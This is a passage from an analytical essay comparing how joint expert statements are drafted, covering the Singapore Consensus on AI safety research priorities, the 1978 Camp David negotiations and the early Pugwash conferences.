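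Singapore wanted to show that experts agreed. In February 2025 the United States and Britain had refused to sign the declaration of the AI summit in Paris. In *There is a global consensus for AI safety despite Paris Summit backlash* (Davies, 2025), Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who contributed to the Singapore text, said Paris had "left a misimpression that people don't agree about AI safety", and that Singapore's government was clever to say that they did. According to the conference website (SCAI, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*), the text "aims to demonstrate substantial consensus". A convener with this aim has a reason to steer the text away from anything that participants would dispute in public.

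### From draft to publication

In 2025 the Expert Planning Committee prepared a consultation draft and sent it to the participants, who commented in several rounds, in writing and in person. The committee built on the *International AI Safety Report*, an evidence survey that Yoshua Bengio chairs. The meeting lasted only one day, so the written rounds probably mattered more than the discussion. The organisers published the result on 8 May, twelve days after the meeting.

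They also collected opinions between the two editions. *Singapore Consensus on AI Safety Priorities*, a page by Concordia AI, advertises a workshop in Singapore on what the next edition should emphasise. Concordia AI hosted it with the Safe AI Forum, which runs IDAIS, and the Singapore AI Safety Hub. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a Singapore government agency, supported it. Participants didn't need to know the 2025 text, but the hosts had to approve each registration. The page shows 38 people attending. A workshop like this brings in people who would not be invited to the main meeting, though the writers are free to ignore their suggestions.

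*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) is unusually explicit about who wrote it. It names a steering committee of 14 people and seven "writing coordinators". The lead writers are Stephen Casper of Harvard, Sören Mindermann of Cambridge and Oskar Galeev of Concordia AI. The other four coordinators work for Concordia AI, IMDA and the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. These three organisations also provide the whole secretariat and each has a seat on the steering committee, so five of the seven coordinators work for organisations that ran the process.

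The writers sent the 2026 draft to the steering committee and all participants, and revised it several times after written and in-person comments. They had more time to edit than in 2025, since the meeting was on 18 and 19 May and the text appeared in July. The committee's role also seems to have changed, because the planning committee is credited with the 2025 draft. But the senior professors may never have written much of the first version, and the second edition may just give credit more accurately.

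Bengio and colleagues do not explain in their account of the process who decided between conflicting comments, but it was most likely the lead writers. The edition names about 120 people, and just three comments from each would have made 360. A committee of busy professors might settle a few of the most contentious points but would not go through a list that long. Its members could still insist on a change if they cared enough. All four founders of IDAIS are on the committee, so the same senior people had influence over both series.

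### What a long text makes possible

The main report is about 40 pages long before the references, and a companion report on AI agents adds about 30. The IDAIS statements are a few pages long at most.

The text is long enough for its writers to separate the parts of a topic that rivals can share from the parts they can't. They call a subject an "area of mutual interest" if competitors lose little by working together on it, as Boeing and Airbus work together on aviation safety. Testing for dangerous capabilities is partly such an area. The 2025 edition explains that a country may want to warn others if it finds that a new system could help criminals worldwide. But methods for drawing more dangerous capabilities out of a system, rather than testing for them, could be too sensitive to share. An official in Washington or Beijing could use this distinction to decide what to discuss with the other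 side, whereas a one-page appeal would probably just call for cooperation on testing.

The drawback is that nobody can tell how many contributors support a particular line. Contributors may not have read every page, and one who dislikes a single sentence is unlikely to withdraw over it. This gives the editors more freedom than the drafter of a short appeal, which every signatory can be expected to read in full. Three changes between the editions show how the editors used that freedom.

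The most modest change concerns risk thresholds, the levels of risk at which somebody has to act. In 2025 the writers called them "useful markers for further intervention". In 2026 thresholds "serve as early warnings or red lines", and a system that could substantially help cyberattackers "may be considered an unacceptable risk". The policy pages of the new edition also ask for research on "clear, operationalizable red lines" for loss of control. This is close to the language of the IDAIS statement from Beijing, though the IDAIS signatories in London had left "red lines" out of their statement three months earlier. The founders of IDAIS may have suggested the phrase, or the writers may have picked it up from the wider debate. The "or" in "early warnings or red lines" lets a company researcher read a threshold as a warning and a campaigner read it as a prohibition, so both can stay on the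 list of contributors.

The two editions of the Singapore Consensus treat loss of control differently. The term refers to scenarios in which AI systems operate outside human control and people have no clear way to regain it. The 2025 edition acknowledges a "lack of expert consensus" on how likely this is. Some experts find it implausible, and others expect it. This description comes from the *International AI Safety Report*, so it covers the field as a whole and doesn't show who at the Singapore meeting held which view. The 2025 edition then uses the disagreement to argue for research into better risk assessment. People who disagree about the danger can still agree that somebody should measure it, which is a large part of why a research agenda is easier to agree on than an appeal.

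The 2026 executive summary has a more worried tone. It describes the ability of AI systems to undermine control as "a major challenge to safety testing in practice" and as an early warning of loss of control. It doesn't mention that experts disagree about how likely loss of control is. A summary has less space for caveats than a full section, so the omission doesn't prove that the writers had changed their minds. But many officials will read only the summary, and they will think the experts are more united than the 2025 text suggested.

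The strongest claim is about biological weapons. The 2025 section on field tests uses biological attacks to illustrate an "uplift study", which measures how much better people do a task with an AI system than without one. Some AI companies had run such studies on planning an attack. At the start of the 2026 chapter on risk assessment, the writers state that a "major, AI-enabled biological attack may be possible within months or years". They cite no source for this frightening forecast, which appears in a document about research priorities. They also warn that some developers are about to release similarly capable models with open weights, which anyone can download and modify, and that these models lack effective safeguards.

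One contributor works for Alibaba, one of the best-known publishers of open-weight models. He may agree with the warning, have argued against it and lost, or never have noticed it. If the organisers had asked for signatures, he would have had to decide whether he could defend the passage at work, and the writers would probably have had to soften it or go without his signature.

The weaker commitment makes it easier for company employees and government officials to take part. The 2026 list includes employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Huawei and ByteDance, and officials from Britain, India, Japan, South Korea and the European Union. Many of them would have needed permission from a legal department or a ministry to sign a text of this length, but could more easily agree to be contributors "in their individual capacities".

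Editors also decide how to arrange the material. In 2025 societal resilience, which means preparing society for accidents and misuse, was part of the chapter on control. In 2026 it has its own chapter, and the writers explain that they made the change because they thought a year of incidents had shown the limits of prevention. It is harder to notice that a diagram in the 2025 edition comes from *Keep the Future Human*, an essay by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute. The diagram presents artificial general intelligence as a combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence, and the writers then propose research into systems that lack one of the three. That may be a good research programme, but Aguirre wrote the essay to argue against building artificial general intelligence, and a contributor who disagrees with him is now associated with his diagram.

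### The rule in the International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report* is just as international and even longer, but it is much clearer about who is responsible for the text. The second edition, from February 2026, lists the chair, writers, advisers and reviewers separately (Bengio, Clare and colleagues 2026). Bengio, as chair, "has ultimate responsibility" for the report and leads a writing team of more than 30 people, who together had "full discretion over its content". Governments and international organisations nominated an Expert Advisory Panel, which "provided technical feedback only". The writers consider comments from advisers and reviewers and incorporate them "where appropriate". So when comments conflict, the writing team and the chair decide, and even advisers nominated by governments have no veto.

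According to the disclaimer, the report "does not necessarily represent the views of the Chair", the other writers and advisers, or the governments that supported it. Bengio, the Chair, is responsible for the text in the way an editor is. He may not agree with it, but he has to make sure that it describes the evidence fairly, including evidence he finds unconvincing. Readers who find a mistake know whom to complain to, and an adviser nominated by China can truthfully tell officials at home that he or she only gave technical feedback.

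The February report lists Adam Gleave, Alan Chan and Dan Hendrycks as "informal reviewers", while the July edition of the Consensus lists them as "contributors". They may have done more work on the Consensus. But if they just commented on a draft both times, readers could learn that only from the term "informal reviewers".

The Consensus can also make the report sound more official than it is by describing it as "backed by 29 national governments". The figure is probably the number of countries that nominated members of the advisory panel, since the February report names 29 of them, including China but not the United States. A reader could easily take "backed" to mean that these governments agree with the contents, which the report's disclaimer rules out.

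The report also does not provide independent support for the Consensus, which draws on it for research proposals and shares several of its writers. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI and Casper belonged to the writing group of the February report and helped to write the 2026 Consensus. Mindermann was scientific adviser to the chair of the report before he became a lead writer of the Consensus. Choosing experienced people makes sense, but the overlap partly explains any agreement between the two documents.

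### Has the text earned its name?

The organisers often write as if everyone who took part had endorsed the result. In *Strengthening global AI Safety*, an article on the OECD's website, IMDA representatives say the 2025 text reflects the "shared priorities of over 100 AI experts from 11 countries". But over 100 people is also how many attended, and the article gives no separate figure for how many of them approved the final version.

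Bengio and colleagues define the people on the 2026 list as conference participants who contributed to the report. They don't set a minimum contribution or mention contributors approving the final text. The conference website is no more specific. SCAI's *Fynn HEIDE* (2025), its profile of the director of the Safe AI Forum, labels him a "Contributor" and describes his career, but not what he contributed. The line about "individual capacities" protects the contributors' employers but does little for the contributors. If anything, it suggests that the views in the text are theirs. Concordia AI had avoided this with the disclaimer in its 2024 readout, and its staff then helped to write the Consensus, so the organisers must have known about the option.

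Neither the list of contributors nor the account of the 2026 process mentions an objection to the text, and the table of contents has no section for reservations. The 2025 passage on loss of control records a disagreement about AI, but no objection to the text itself. The organisers call the Consensus a "living document" and invite further comments, so a contributor who disagrees with the text could still influence the next edition, although the current one lists their name without their objection.

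The word "consensus" is fair for the claim that these subjects deserve research. Few people who work on AI safety would object to better tests or more reliable monitoring, and funders benefit from knowing that Chinese and American experts were willing to put their names to the same agenda. The word is much less convincing for the forecasts and the choice of what is most urgent. The 2026 policy pages cover seven areas, from cyberattacks to mental health, and the writers say the pages list the research directions that "experts judge most urgent". Their account of the process describes rounds of feedback but no vote or survey, so it is unclear how they found out what the experts judged.

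The Singapore organisers already had the contributors' email addresses and a list of priorities, so they could have run a survey like the one Guest and colleagues used for their guide. Readers would then know whether 55 or 95 percent of the contributors wanted research on red lines.

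## Camp David, 1978: one draft kept by the mediator

Historians can follow the drafting at Camp David much more closely than that of the AI statements, because many of the successive drafts survive in American archives. Jimmy Carter mediated between President Anwar Sadat of Egypt and Prime Minister Menachem Begin of Israel at Camp David, the presidential retreat in Maryland, from 5 to 17 September 1978. This was official diplomacy, and both leaders could commit their governments. But like the convener of an unofficial workshop, Carter's team had to get two hostile groups to sign one text.

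The drafts are better documented than the conversations about them. The US State Department's Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on the summit's records reports significant gaps and no official record of the American delegation's internal discussions. The most complete official source is the Office of the Historian's *Draft Summary of Meetings*, a chronology by the National Security Council staff that historians later annotated from the participants' diaries and memoirs.

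### The one-text procedure

Roger Fisher, a Harvard law professor, and his colleague William Ury made the method famous in *Getting to Yes*, their 1981 negotiation handbook. They imagine an architect designing a house for a husband and wife who disagree about it. If the husband and wife each draw a plan, each will defend it, and every change will feel like a concession. The architect instead asks them what they need and why, and writes a list. They don't have to accept the list, only say what is wrong with it. The architect then sketches a plan, asks for criticism again, and revises the plan until he can't improve it. He asks the couple for a yes or a no only at the end.

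Fisher and Ury reasoned that people hate making concessions but find criticism easy. Criticizing a draft also lets each side tell the drafter what matters to it without giving anything away, and neither side has to accept a text that its adversary wrote. *Overview of the One-Text Procedure*, a short guide to the method, explicitly puts "all drafting authority in the hands of a single drafter or drafting team" and lets everyone else take part only as critics.

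In *A History of Roger Fisher's Single Negotiating Text*, Simmons credits Fisher with creating the method, though Fisher and Ury credited the international lawyer Louis Sohn. Simmons also presents Camp David as a successful use of the method, which is broadly right, but the Americans adopted it only after another approach had failed, and they didn't follow it strictly.

### Thirteen days, nine of them with an American draft

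Carter told Sadat on the first day that he would hold back any American proposal until Sadat and Begin had explored their differences. Sadat had brought his own proposal, which he presented to Begin on 6 September. The next morning Begin told Carter that it "smacks of a victorious state dictating peace to the defeated" and that he would ask Sadat to withdraw it. Carter persuaded him to call it unacceptable instead. The three leaders met twice more that day, and Carter described the talks as "very, very bitter". The chronology lists no later negotiating session with all three of them.

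On 8 September Carter told each leader separately that the Americans would write a text. The job went to Harold Saunders, the assistant secretary of state for the Middle East, who later ran workshops where the participants did the writing. The Jewish Virtual Library's *Camp David Negotiations*, a diary of the summit, adds that Carter listed "Necessary Elements of Agreement" to guide the drafting team.

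Saunders finished a draft on 9 September. *Draft Text Prepared by the Assistant Secretary of State* has a preamble and 15 numbered points, and is written as if the negotiation were already over. It begins by stating that Sadat and Begin "have agreed on the following framework", with a blank for the date on which they would finish. Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state, pencilled small changes in the margin. Beside a clause on the withdrawal of Israeli forces and settlements he wrote "from Sinai", which would stop anyone from applying the clause to the West Bank.

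The Israelis saw the American text first, on the afternoon of 10 September. They came back with objections that evening, and the meeting went on until three in the morning. Vance kept a master copy and recorded on it which Israeli changes to accept or reject. Later that morning, Carter took Sadat through a version that the Americans had already revised in response to the Israeli comments. The Egyptian foreign minister, Muhammad Ibrahim Kamel, complained that evening that the paper was a retreat from earlier American positions. His delegation handed over written comments the next day.

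Until 13 September the Americans followed the procedure, asking each side for comments rather than consent and deciding for themselves what to do with them. That day Carter redrafted the framework with Aharon Barak, Israel's attorney general, and Osama el-Baz, an Egyptian diplomat, for almost eleven hours. Vance continued with the same two men for another six and a half hours the next day. An American still chaired the drafting, but each side now had someone in the room who could propose wording and hear the other side's answer.

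On 12 September Carter wrote a second text by hand, his own proposal for the Sinai, the Egyptian peninsula that Israel had occupied since 1967. This time Sadat saw the draft first. He asked for two changes, and Carter promised to show him the typed copy before the Israelis got it. The DocsTeach page *Jimmy Carter's Handwritten Notes About a "Framework for a Settlement"* identifies this draft as the origin of the second Camp David agreement, the framework for a peace treaty. So the Americans kept one text for each agreement, and each side saw one of them first.

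Fisher and Ury wrote that the Americans produced some 23 drafts in thirteen days, and many later accounts repeat the number. The diplomatic record doesn't confirm it. For the main framework, the Office of the Historian's documents mention versions dated 9, 10, 11 and 12 September, and *Handwritten Note Prepared by the Ambassador to Israel (Lewis)* mentions one of 15 September, which makes six with the signed text. Samuel Lewis, the American ambassador, kept a file of successive drafts, and Carter's papers contain several undated versions of the Sinai text, but the published documents give no total for either. Twenty-three is possible if it includes the Sinai drafts and partial rewrites. But the thirteen days are misleading, because there was no American draft until the fifth day, and 23 drafts in the remaining nine days would have meant two or three a day.

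Criticism changed the wording of one passage. Saunders's preamble based negotiations on all the principles of UN Security Council Resolution 242, "including the inadmissibility of the acquisition of territory by war". Begin disliked the phrase because it suggested that Israel had to give back what it took in 1967, and he was still arguing with Carter about it on 12 September. The signed version, the United Nations' *Framework for Peace in the Middle East* (1978), calls Resolution 242 "in all its parts" the agreed basis for a settlement. Because the resolution's own preamble contains the phrase, Sadat could say that the agreement kept the principle, while Begin could say that the text he signed did not state it.

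### How much the drafter can get

Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal published the standard model of a drafter's power in the same year, in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978). In their model of local budgets, an official body such as a school board proposes an amount of spending, and voters can only accept or reject it. If they reject it, spending reverts to a fixed level.

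Suppose the deciding voter would ideally spend 5 and the fall-back is 3. That voter will accept anything up to 7, because 7 is no further from 5 than 3 is. A board that wants to spend as much as possible will propose 7. In general, a voter with ideal point *m* and a lower fall-back *q* accepts anything up to 2*m* − *q*. If the fall-back drops to 1 and the voter's ideal stays at 5, the voter will accept 9. The board can get more spending approved when rejection would hurt the voter more.

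If participants can't agree on a joint statement, there is no statement. Suppose three participants prefer texts at 2, 5 and 8 on a scale of how demanding the text is, and each will sign any text within 4 points of their preference.

| Participant's preferred text | Least demanding text they would sign | Most demanding text they would sign |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | No lower limit on the scale | 6 |
| 5 | 1 | 9 |
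| 8 | 4 | 12 |

Only texts from 4 to 6 can get all three signatures. The most demanding participant won't sign anything below 4 (8 − 4), and the least demanding won't sign anything above 6 (2 + 4). A convener who prefers 8 writes a text at 6, and one who prefers 3 writes a text at 4. Both can truthfully announce that everyone agreed, and a reader who sees only the published text can't tell how much of it reflects the convener's preference.

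Without the participant at 2, the range becomes 4 to 9, and the convener who prefers 8 gets 8. Removing that one guest while keeping the same convener moved the text by two points, as much as changing the convener did with the same guest list. So choosing who is invited can matter as much as drafting.

The participant at 5 makes no difference, because the other two can agree only on texts from 4 to 6 whether or not he attends. When everyone has to agree, a convener can invite a dozen such moderates without losing any freedom in drafting. Someone at 11 would prevent any statement, because that person signs nothing below 7 and the participant at 2 signs nothing above 6. With opt-in signature, the convener could invite everyone, write a text at 8 and do without the signature of the participant at 2.

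The main framework at Camp David dealt with the future of the West Bank and Gaza, but neither the Palestinians nor Jordan took part in writing it. Saunders's draft provided for Jordan to join later negotiations, with Palestinian advisers whom Jordan and Egypt would select. A Palestinian delegation with a veto would very likely have refused any text that Begin could sign. Leaving the Palestinians out made an agreement possible, but the agreement then depended on the later cooperation of people who had not accepted it.

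Kamel, a member of the Egyptian delegation, pointed out that the draft did not call Israeli settlements illegal. According to the Center for Israel Education's *September 11, 1978*, Vance answered that Carter would mention in a speech the American view that they were illegal. The speech would not have changed the draft. Sadat tightly controlled what his advisers contributed, and only his consent counted. Kamel resigned after the signing ceremony.

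### What criticism does to the drafter's power

The model gives the most the drafter could get. It assumes that the participants must accept or reject the text as written, that the drafter knows their limits, and that a single scale captures everything they care about. Open criticism of a single draft weakens all three assumptions, though not equally.

If participants can send the text back, the one at 2 can ask for 4 and wait instead of accepting 6. The convener who prefers 8 would probably rather have a mild statement than none, so a threat to end without one isn't very credible. The result will then lie between 4 and 6, depending on who is more patient and who would lose more from failure. At Camp David, both sides were still changing the text on the last afternoon. Sadat's announcement on 15 September that he was leaving reminded Carter that a mediator can also lose from failure.

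But Fisher and Ury's procedure ends with a yes or a no, so the last round is again a take-it-or-leave-it offer. By then the participants have spent days on the text and the press is waiting. A convener who collects comments for a week but sends out the final version an hour before the closing session has most of the power the model describes.

A drafter who doesn't know what participants will sign has to be careful. If the convener wrongly believes that the participant at 2 will sign a text at 7, he writes 7 and gets no joint statement, so he may settle for 5 to be safe. Asking for criticism helps him learn the participants' limits, but it also gives them a reason to exaggerate their objections. Someone who would accept 6 may well say that 5 is the limit.

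Carter had an advantage that few conveners will have. Along with a tough public proposal, Sadat had given him three typed pages of concessions he was prepared to make. Carter therefore knew a good deal about Sadat's limits before Saunders began drafting, but he had no such list from Begin. This may be why the Americans showed the main draft to the Israelis first, since they still had to discover Israel's limits. Sadat's early frankness also made it easier to move the text towards Begin's position.

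The single scale is the least realistic assumption. Sadat cared most about getting the whole of the Sinai back. On 15 September, Carter told him that he, Carter, had "maximum flexibility" on the West Bank and Gaza as long as the agreement protected Palestinian rights, and Sadat agreed. A drafter who hears this in a criticism session can offer a trade that both sides prefer to any compromise on a single issue. This makes him more useful to the parties, so they may let him keep control of the draft.

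The protection that criticism gives also depends on who hears it. Until 13 September the Americans mostly took comments from each side separately. Apart from visits to Sadat by Ezer Weizman, the Israeli defence minister, each delegation had to rely on the Americans to learn what the other would accept. A mediator in this position can present his own preference as the other side's demand. There is no evidence that Vance did so, and he told the Israelis which of their suggestions he had rejected. A workshop convener could circulate all the comments to everyone to remove the suspicion.

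Carter could also put American resources behind the text. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, later promised to consult Israel about American help in moving its Sinai air bases to the Negev desert. In *Camp David*, Princen (1991) argues that Carter wanted the advantages of a facilitator but that his office forced him into ordinary power politics. Most conveners of expert workshops have nothing comparable to offer, so they depend more on the wording and the guest list.

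### Words that each side could read in its own way

When no wording satisfies both sides, a drafter can look for a word that means different things to each of them. One example from Camp David is the word "also", which caused difficulty in a clause on the final status of the West Bank and Gaza. Barak proposed the word knowing that the Egyptians might read it differently. Lewis recorded Barak's explanation on the evening of 15 September in his *Handwritten Note Prepared by the Ambassador to Israel (Lewis)*. Barak said he took the word to mean that a final solution also had to cover other claims to sovereignty, such as those of Israel and Jordan, but that to the Egyptians it could also mean self-determination.

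Two days later Barak accepted the phrase "shall govern themselves" for the Palestinians. But the *Handwritten Note Prepared by the Ambassador to Israel (Lewis)* on that meeting shows that Barak wanted Israel's interpretation, "through their autonomous institutions", added to the minutes. An institution can be autonomous without being sovereign, so the addition removed much of the self-government that the phrase seemed to grant, but readers of the agreement would see only the phrase.

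The Americans handled another difference more openly. Carter wrote to Begin acknowledging that Israel understood "Palestinians" to mean "Palestinian Arabs" and "West Bank" to mean "Judea and Samaria", the biblical names for the territory. His letter was one of nine that accompanied the frameworks, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on the last day of the summit. The American government published the letters on 22 September, so anyone could see that the parties had not agreed on what the words meant.

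### The settlement freeze

The most consequential disagreement concerned Israeli settlements in the West Bank and Gaza. Saunders had written that Israel would establish no new settlements "during these negotiations" and would not expand existing ones. Vance put brackets around the phrase and underlined "these negotiations". He may already have seen that it was ambiguous. Egypt and Israel were to negotiate a peace treaty within three months, but the negotiations over self-government in the West Bank and Gaza had no deadline. Depending on which negotiations the phrase meant, the freeze could end by Christmas or might last for years.

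Carter, Vance, Begin, Barak and the Israeli foreign minister, Moshe Dayan, discussed the clause on settlements late on 16 September. By Carter's account, Begin offered a three-month freeze, then a ban on civilian settlements only, then a limit on the number of new ones, and Carter rejected each offer. *Note Prepared by President Carter* says they finally agreed on a text that ruled out new settlements after the signing "and during the negotiations" and left decisions about future settlements to the negotiating parties. Begin would put this in a public letter instead of the framework.

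Barak's notes, which Stein (2023) publishes in English in *September 20, 1978*, give a different ending. Carter reads out his formula and Begin replies, "I will think it over and let you know by tomorrow." The formula is also slightly different, because only Barak's version lets the parties agree to exceptions.

Stein plainly finds Barak's record more convincing, and it has the advantage of reporting what each man said. But Barak stopped taking notes before the meeting ended, and later edited them "to the best of my memory". Carter signed his own note on 20 September, the same date as Barak's protocol, after the dispute had begun. Neither document is a neutral transcript, and William Quandt, who was on the American team, concluded that nobody will ever know exactly what happened in the meeting.

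On the afternoon of 17 September Barak brought Carter a letter from Begin that promised a freeze only for the agreed period of negotiations on "the peace treaty". Carter told Barak that this was unsatisfactory and read him the text from the night before. He then spent the last hours on other problems, including a vote in the Israeli parliament on the Sinai settlements. The three leaders signed the frameworks that evening. None of the nine published letters deals with the freeze in the West Bank and Gaza.

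Ten days later Begin read Ambassador Lewis a shorter version, which the Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Embassy in Israel to the Department of State* quotes. The wording had changed as follows:

| Date | Text | How long the freeze lasts | Expansion of existing settlements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 September | Saunders's draft | "During these negotiations" | Forbidden |
| 16 September | American draft before the evening meeting | After signature and "during the negotiations" | Forbidden unless the parties agree otherwise |
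| 16 September | Text that Carter says Begin accepted | After signature and "during the negotiations" | Not mentioned |
| 17 September | Begin's letter | The agreed period of negotiations on "the peace treaty" | Not mentioned |
| 27 September | Begin's shorter version | The same period, with "three months" in brackets | Not mentioned |

The ambiguity in the clause may not have been deliberate. Carter thought it "clear and obvious" that the negotiations were those on the West Bank and Gaza. But in Barak's notes, Vance asks the Israelis what they mean by "negotiations", and Barak explains that there are two sets with different timetables. Everyone in the room therefore knew that the word could mean either, and Carter's formula didn't specify which. Adding "on self-government in the West Bank and Gaza" would have forced Begin to accept or refuse an open-ended freeze that night. Begin later told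 Lewis that he could never have agreed to such a freeze, because it would let Arabs veto Israeli settlements.

Moving the clause into a letter mattered as much as the wording. The Americans drafted the framework, and Begin could only object to their text. But Begin wrote the letter to Carter himself, so Carter could either accept what he sent or postpone a ceremony that the world was expecting. Carter chose to sign first and settle the letter afterwards, when he had much less leverage.

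He then had to deal with Sadat, who had signed believing that Begin had accepted the American text. Lewis told Begin that Carter's credibility with Sadat was at stake, and offered a compromise under which later settlements would be negotiated. Begin refused. His party was in revolt over the concessions he had already made, and he said he would not go beyond three months even if the Sinai negotiations lasted six. At the end of October he wrote to Carter that Israel would also add several hundred families to existing settlements, according to a second *Telegram From the Embassy in Israel to the Department of State* published by the Office of the Historian. Carter's version of the clause would not have prevented this, because by his own account he had already given up the ban on expansion.

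The dispute spread beyond the people who had been in the room. Stein writes that American officials toured the Middle East telling Arab leaders that Begin had promised a five-year freeze, although neither Carter's text nor Barak's contains that number. When Israel kept building, Saudi and Jordanian leaders came to doubt Carter's promises and his ability to restrain Israel. The framework depended on Jordan joining the next round of talks.

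## Pugwash statements and a study group that issued none

The first Pugwash conference, in July 1957, needed the agreement of 22 scientists from ten countries, none of whom could commit a government, whereas the Americans at Camp David needed the signatures of two leaders. The scientists met at a lodge in Pugwash, a fishing village in Nova Scotia, to discuss the dangers of nuclear weapons. One of the organisers was Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had worked on the American atomic bomb. In *The Early Days of Pugwash*, Rotblat (2001) recalls that the organisers thought the meeting would probably break up in disagreement. It ended with a joint statement and a plan to continue. The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with Rotblat.

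### Who wrote the first two texts

The idea of a conference came from the Russell-Einstein Manifesto, an appeal against nuclear war that the philosopher Bertrand Russell wrote in 1955. He persuaded ten eminent scientists to sign it, including Albert Einstein. He also sent a draft to the Soviet physicist Dmitri Skobeltsyn. With the approval of the Communist Party leadership, Skobeltsyn replied that he was interested but wanted to meet and edit the final version. Russell published the manifesto without any Soviet revisions. The historian Fabian Lüscher, a contributor to Kraft and Sachse's *Science, (Anti-)Communism and Diplomacy* (2020), thinks this may partly explain why no Soviet scientist signed it.

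Russell took more care over the conference. In October 1956 he met Aleksandr Topchiev, a vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, in a Welsh village. According to Topchiev's notes, Russell told him that the participants would adopt resolutions unanimously, so "disputed political questions" would stay off the agenda. The consent rule had therefore narrowed the subjects a statement could cover more than eight months before the participants could draft one.

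Rotblat worked out the agenda with Eugene Rabinowitch, an American biophysicist who edited the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. They chose three subjects: the hazards of nuclear energy, its international control, and the responsibilities of scientists. The participants divided into three committees. The first produced what was probably the earliest agreement between Eastern and Western scientists on the effects of nuclear tests, and the third listed eleven shared beliefs. Russell had convened the conference but sent a recorded message instead of attending, according to McMaster University's *The First Pugwash Conference*, so he can't have written the statement there. Rotblat doesn't say who turned the committees' findings into a statement. He and Rabinowitch are the obvious candidates, since they had chosen the subjects, but other participants could have written parts of it in their committees.

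Accounts of the mood differ. Rotblat remembers broad agreement on the main points, which he credits to the participants' scientific training and respect for each other's work. Topchiev reported to the Soviet Academy a month later that there had been fierce political disagreements, especially between the Americans and the Soviets. He didn't describe them, though Lüscher mentions international control of nuclear material as a subject on which Topchiev had to show that he had conceded nothing. Topchiev had a reason to exaggerate the disagreements, and Rotblat, as a founder, had a reason to play them down. Both accounts could also be true if the participants left the worst disputes out of the text.

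Pugwash (1957) released the statement as "unanimously adopted by the scientists whose names are below". Leo Szilard, one of the most prominent American physicists to campaign on nuclear weapons, and the Canadian John S. Foster appear in the group photograph but not on the list. The wording is accurate because everyone who signed the text agreed with it, but that would be true of any signed statement. Neither man's reason for not signing is known. Szilard argued later that year for small meetings aimed at governments, so he may have thought a public statement was the wrong thing to produce.

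Many of his colleagues seem to have agreed with him. In late 1957 Rotblat and Rabinowitch asked a small sample of American and British scientists what kind of meetings Pugwash should hold. Only a few wanted large ones that issued resolutions to the world. The great majority preferred smaller meetings, either to clarify the scientists' own thinking or to influence governments. Nobody seems to have asked Soviet scientists. The Continuing Committee, a group of five that had taken charge of Pugwash, decided in December to hold large public meetings only rarely.

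The third Pugwash conference met at Kitzbühel in Austria in September 1958 and then moved to Vienna, where nearly 10,000 people came to hear ten scientists speak. There Pugwash issued the Vienna Declaration, a six-page text in seven sections that run from the need to end war to the responsibilities of scientists. The declaration built on the eleven beliefs from 1957. Kraft and Sachse credit the Continuing Committee with formulating it, and describe a painstaking process of several drafts in which Rabinowitch and Rotblat were closely involved.

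They do not say which of the two wrote the first draft, but Rabinowitch is the better guess. He had been the main writer of the Franck Report, a 1945 appeal by atomic scientists against using the bomb on civilians, and he wrote more than 100 leading articles for the *Bulletin*. Rotblat describes how the declaration was released but not how it was written, and he mentions nobody who refused to support it.

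In March 1959 the Pugwash Continuing Committee (1959) sent the declaration to scientists around the world with a questionnaire. Sachse (2020), in *Patronage Impossible*, puts the number of recipients at 35,000, and Rotblat writes that thousands endorsed the text. They had no chance to change it, so their support shows only that it was popular among scientists.

### Soviet uses of the 1957 statement

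Western critics called Pugwash a tool of Soviet propaganda. Lüscher's findings in the Soviet archives support part of that charge.

The statement came out on 11 July 1957, and on 2 August the Soviet party's Central Committee ordered extensive press coverage of Pugwash. The foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, had pointed out that the government could use the growing movement of scientists to strengthen its own demand for disarmament. By 13 August, a total of 198 Soviet scientists had signed a text that praised Pugwash and supported Moscow's latest proposal, a pause in nuclear testing without inspections. Three days later, Topchiev and Skobeltsyn published almost identical articles in *Pravda* and *Izvestia*. In September more than 2,000 scientists and scholars gathered in Moscow, where the Nobel laureate Nikolai Semenov said he was happy that the government shared the scientists' view of atomic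 weapons.

The party also supervised the delegates. It approved the members of the 1957 delegation. One of them, Vladimir Pavlichenko, was officially an interpreter but monitored the meeting for the KGB. Guest and colleagues cite the imbalance between Soviet and American participants as a precedent for AI dialogues in which the Chinese side is closer to its government. For the second conference, at Lac Beauport in Canada in 1958, the Soviet delegates received twelve pages of instructions. They were to mention the new Soviet satellites, press for a ban on nuclear tests, and blame radiation dangers on weapons while denying that peaceful nuclear energy posed any.

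Rotblat admits that the Soviet government tried to use Pugwash but says it did not succeed. His example is from 1960, when Topchiev formally invited Pugwash to send delegates to a disarmament congress in Moscow. Rotblat opposed this because it would discredit Pugwash in the West, and the committee declined. He writes that Topchiev afterwards took him aside and thanked him warmly for opposing the proposal. The story is plausible, but Topchiev died in 1962 and Rotblat published it in 2001, so it depends on Rotblat's memory alone.

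It also doesn't answer the complaint about 1957. Pugwash could refuse to attend a congress, but it couldn't stop *Pravda* from praising a published statement. Rotblat's better reply is that Pugwash and the Soviet government both called for nuclear disarmament, for different reasons. Moscow did not have to dictate a text that already suited it. The unanimity rule probably helped too, because it kept out anything the Soviet delegates had to refuse. The Americans had the same protection, but their government was less keen on a test ban and had little use for the result.

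So the charge is right about how the Soviet government used the statement, but much weaker about who wrote it. Lüscher describes the Soviet scientists as loyal both to the party and to their foreign colleagues, so they weren't simply mouthpieces. Both loyalties could lead them to support the same sentence.

### Cyrus Eaton's money

Another source of American suspicion was Cyrus Eaton, an Ohio industrialist who owned the lodge in Pugwash. He wrote to Russell within days of the manifesto and offered to finance a meeting there "anonymously". Russell and his colleagues first planned to meet in India, but turned to Eaton after the Suez crisis made that impossible. Eaton alone paid for the first two conferences. His assistant, Betty Royon, and her staff typed the papers, compiled the proceedings and later mailed the questionnaire on the Vienna Declaration.

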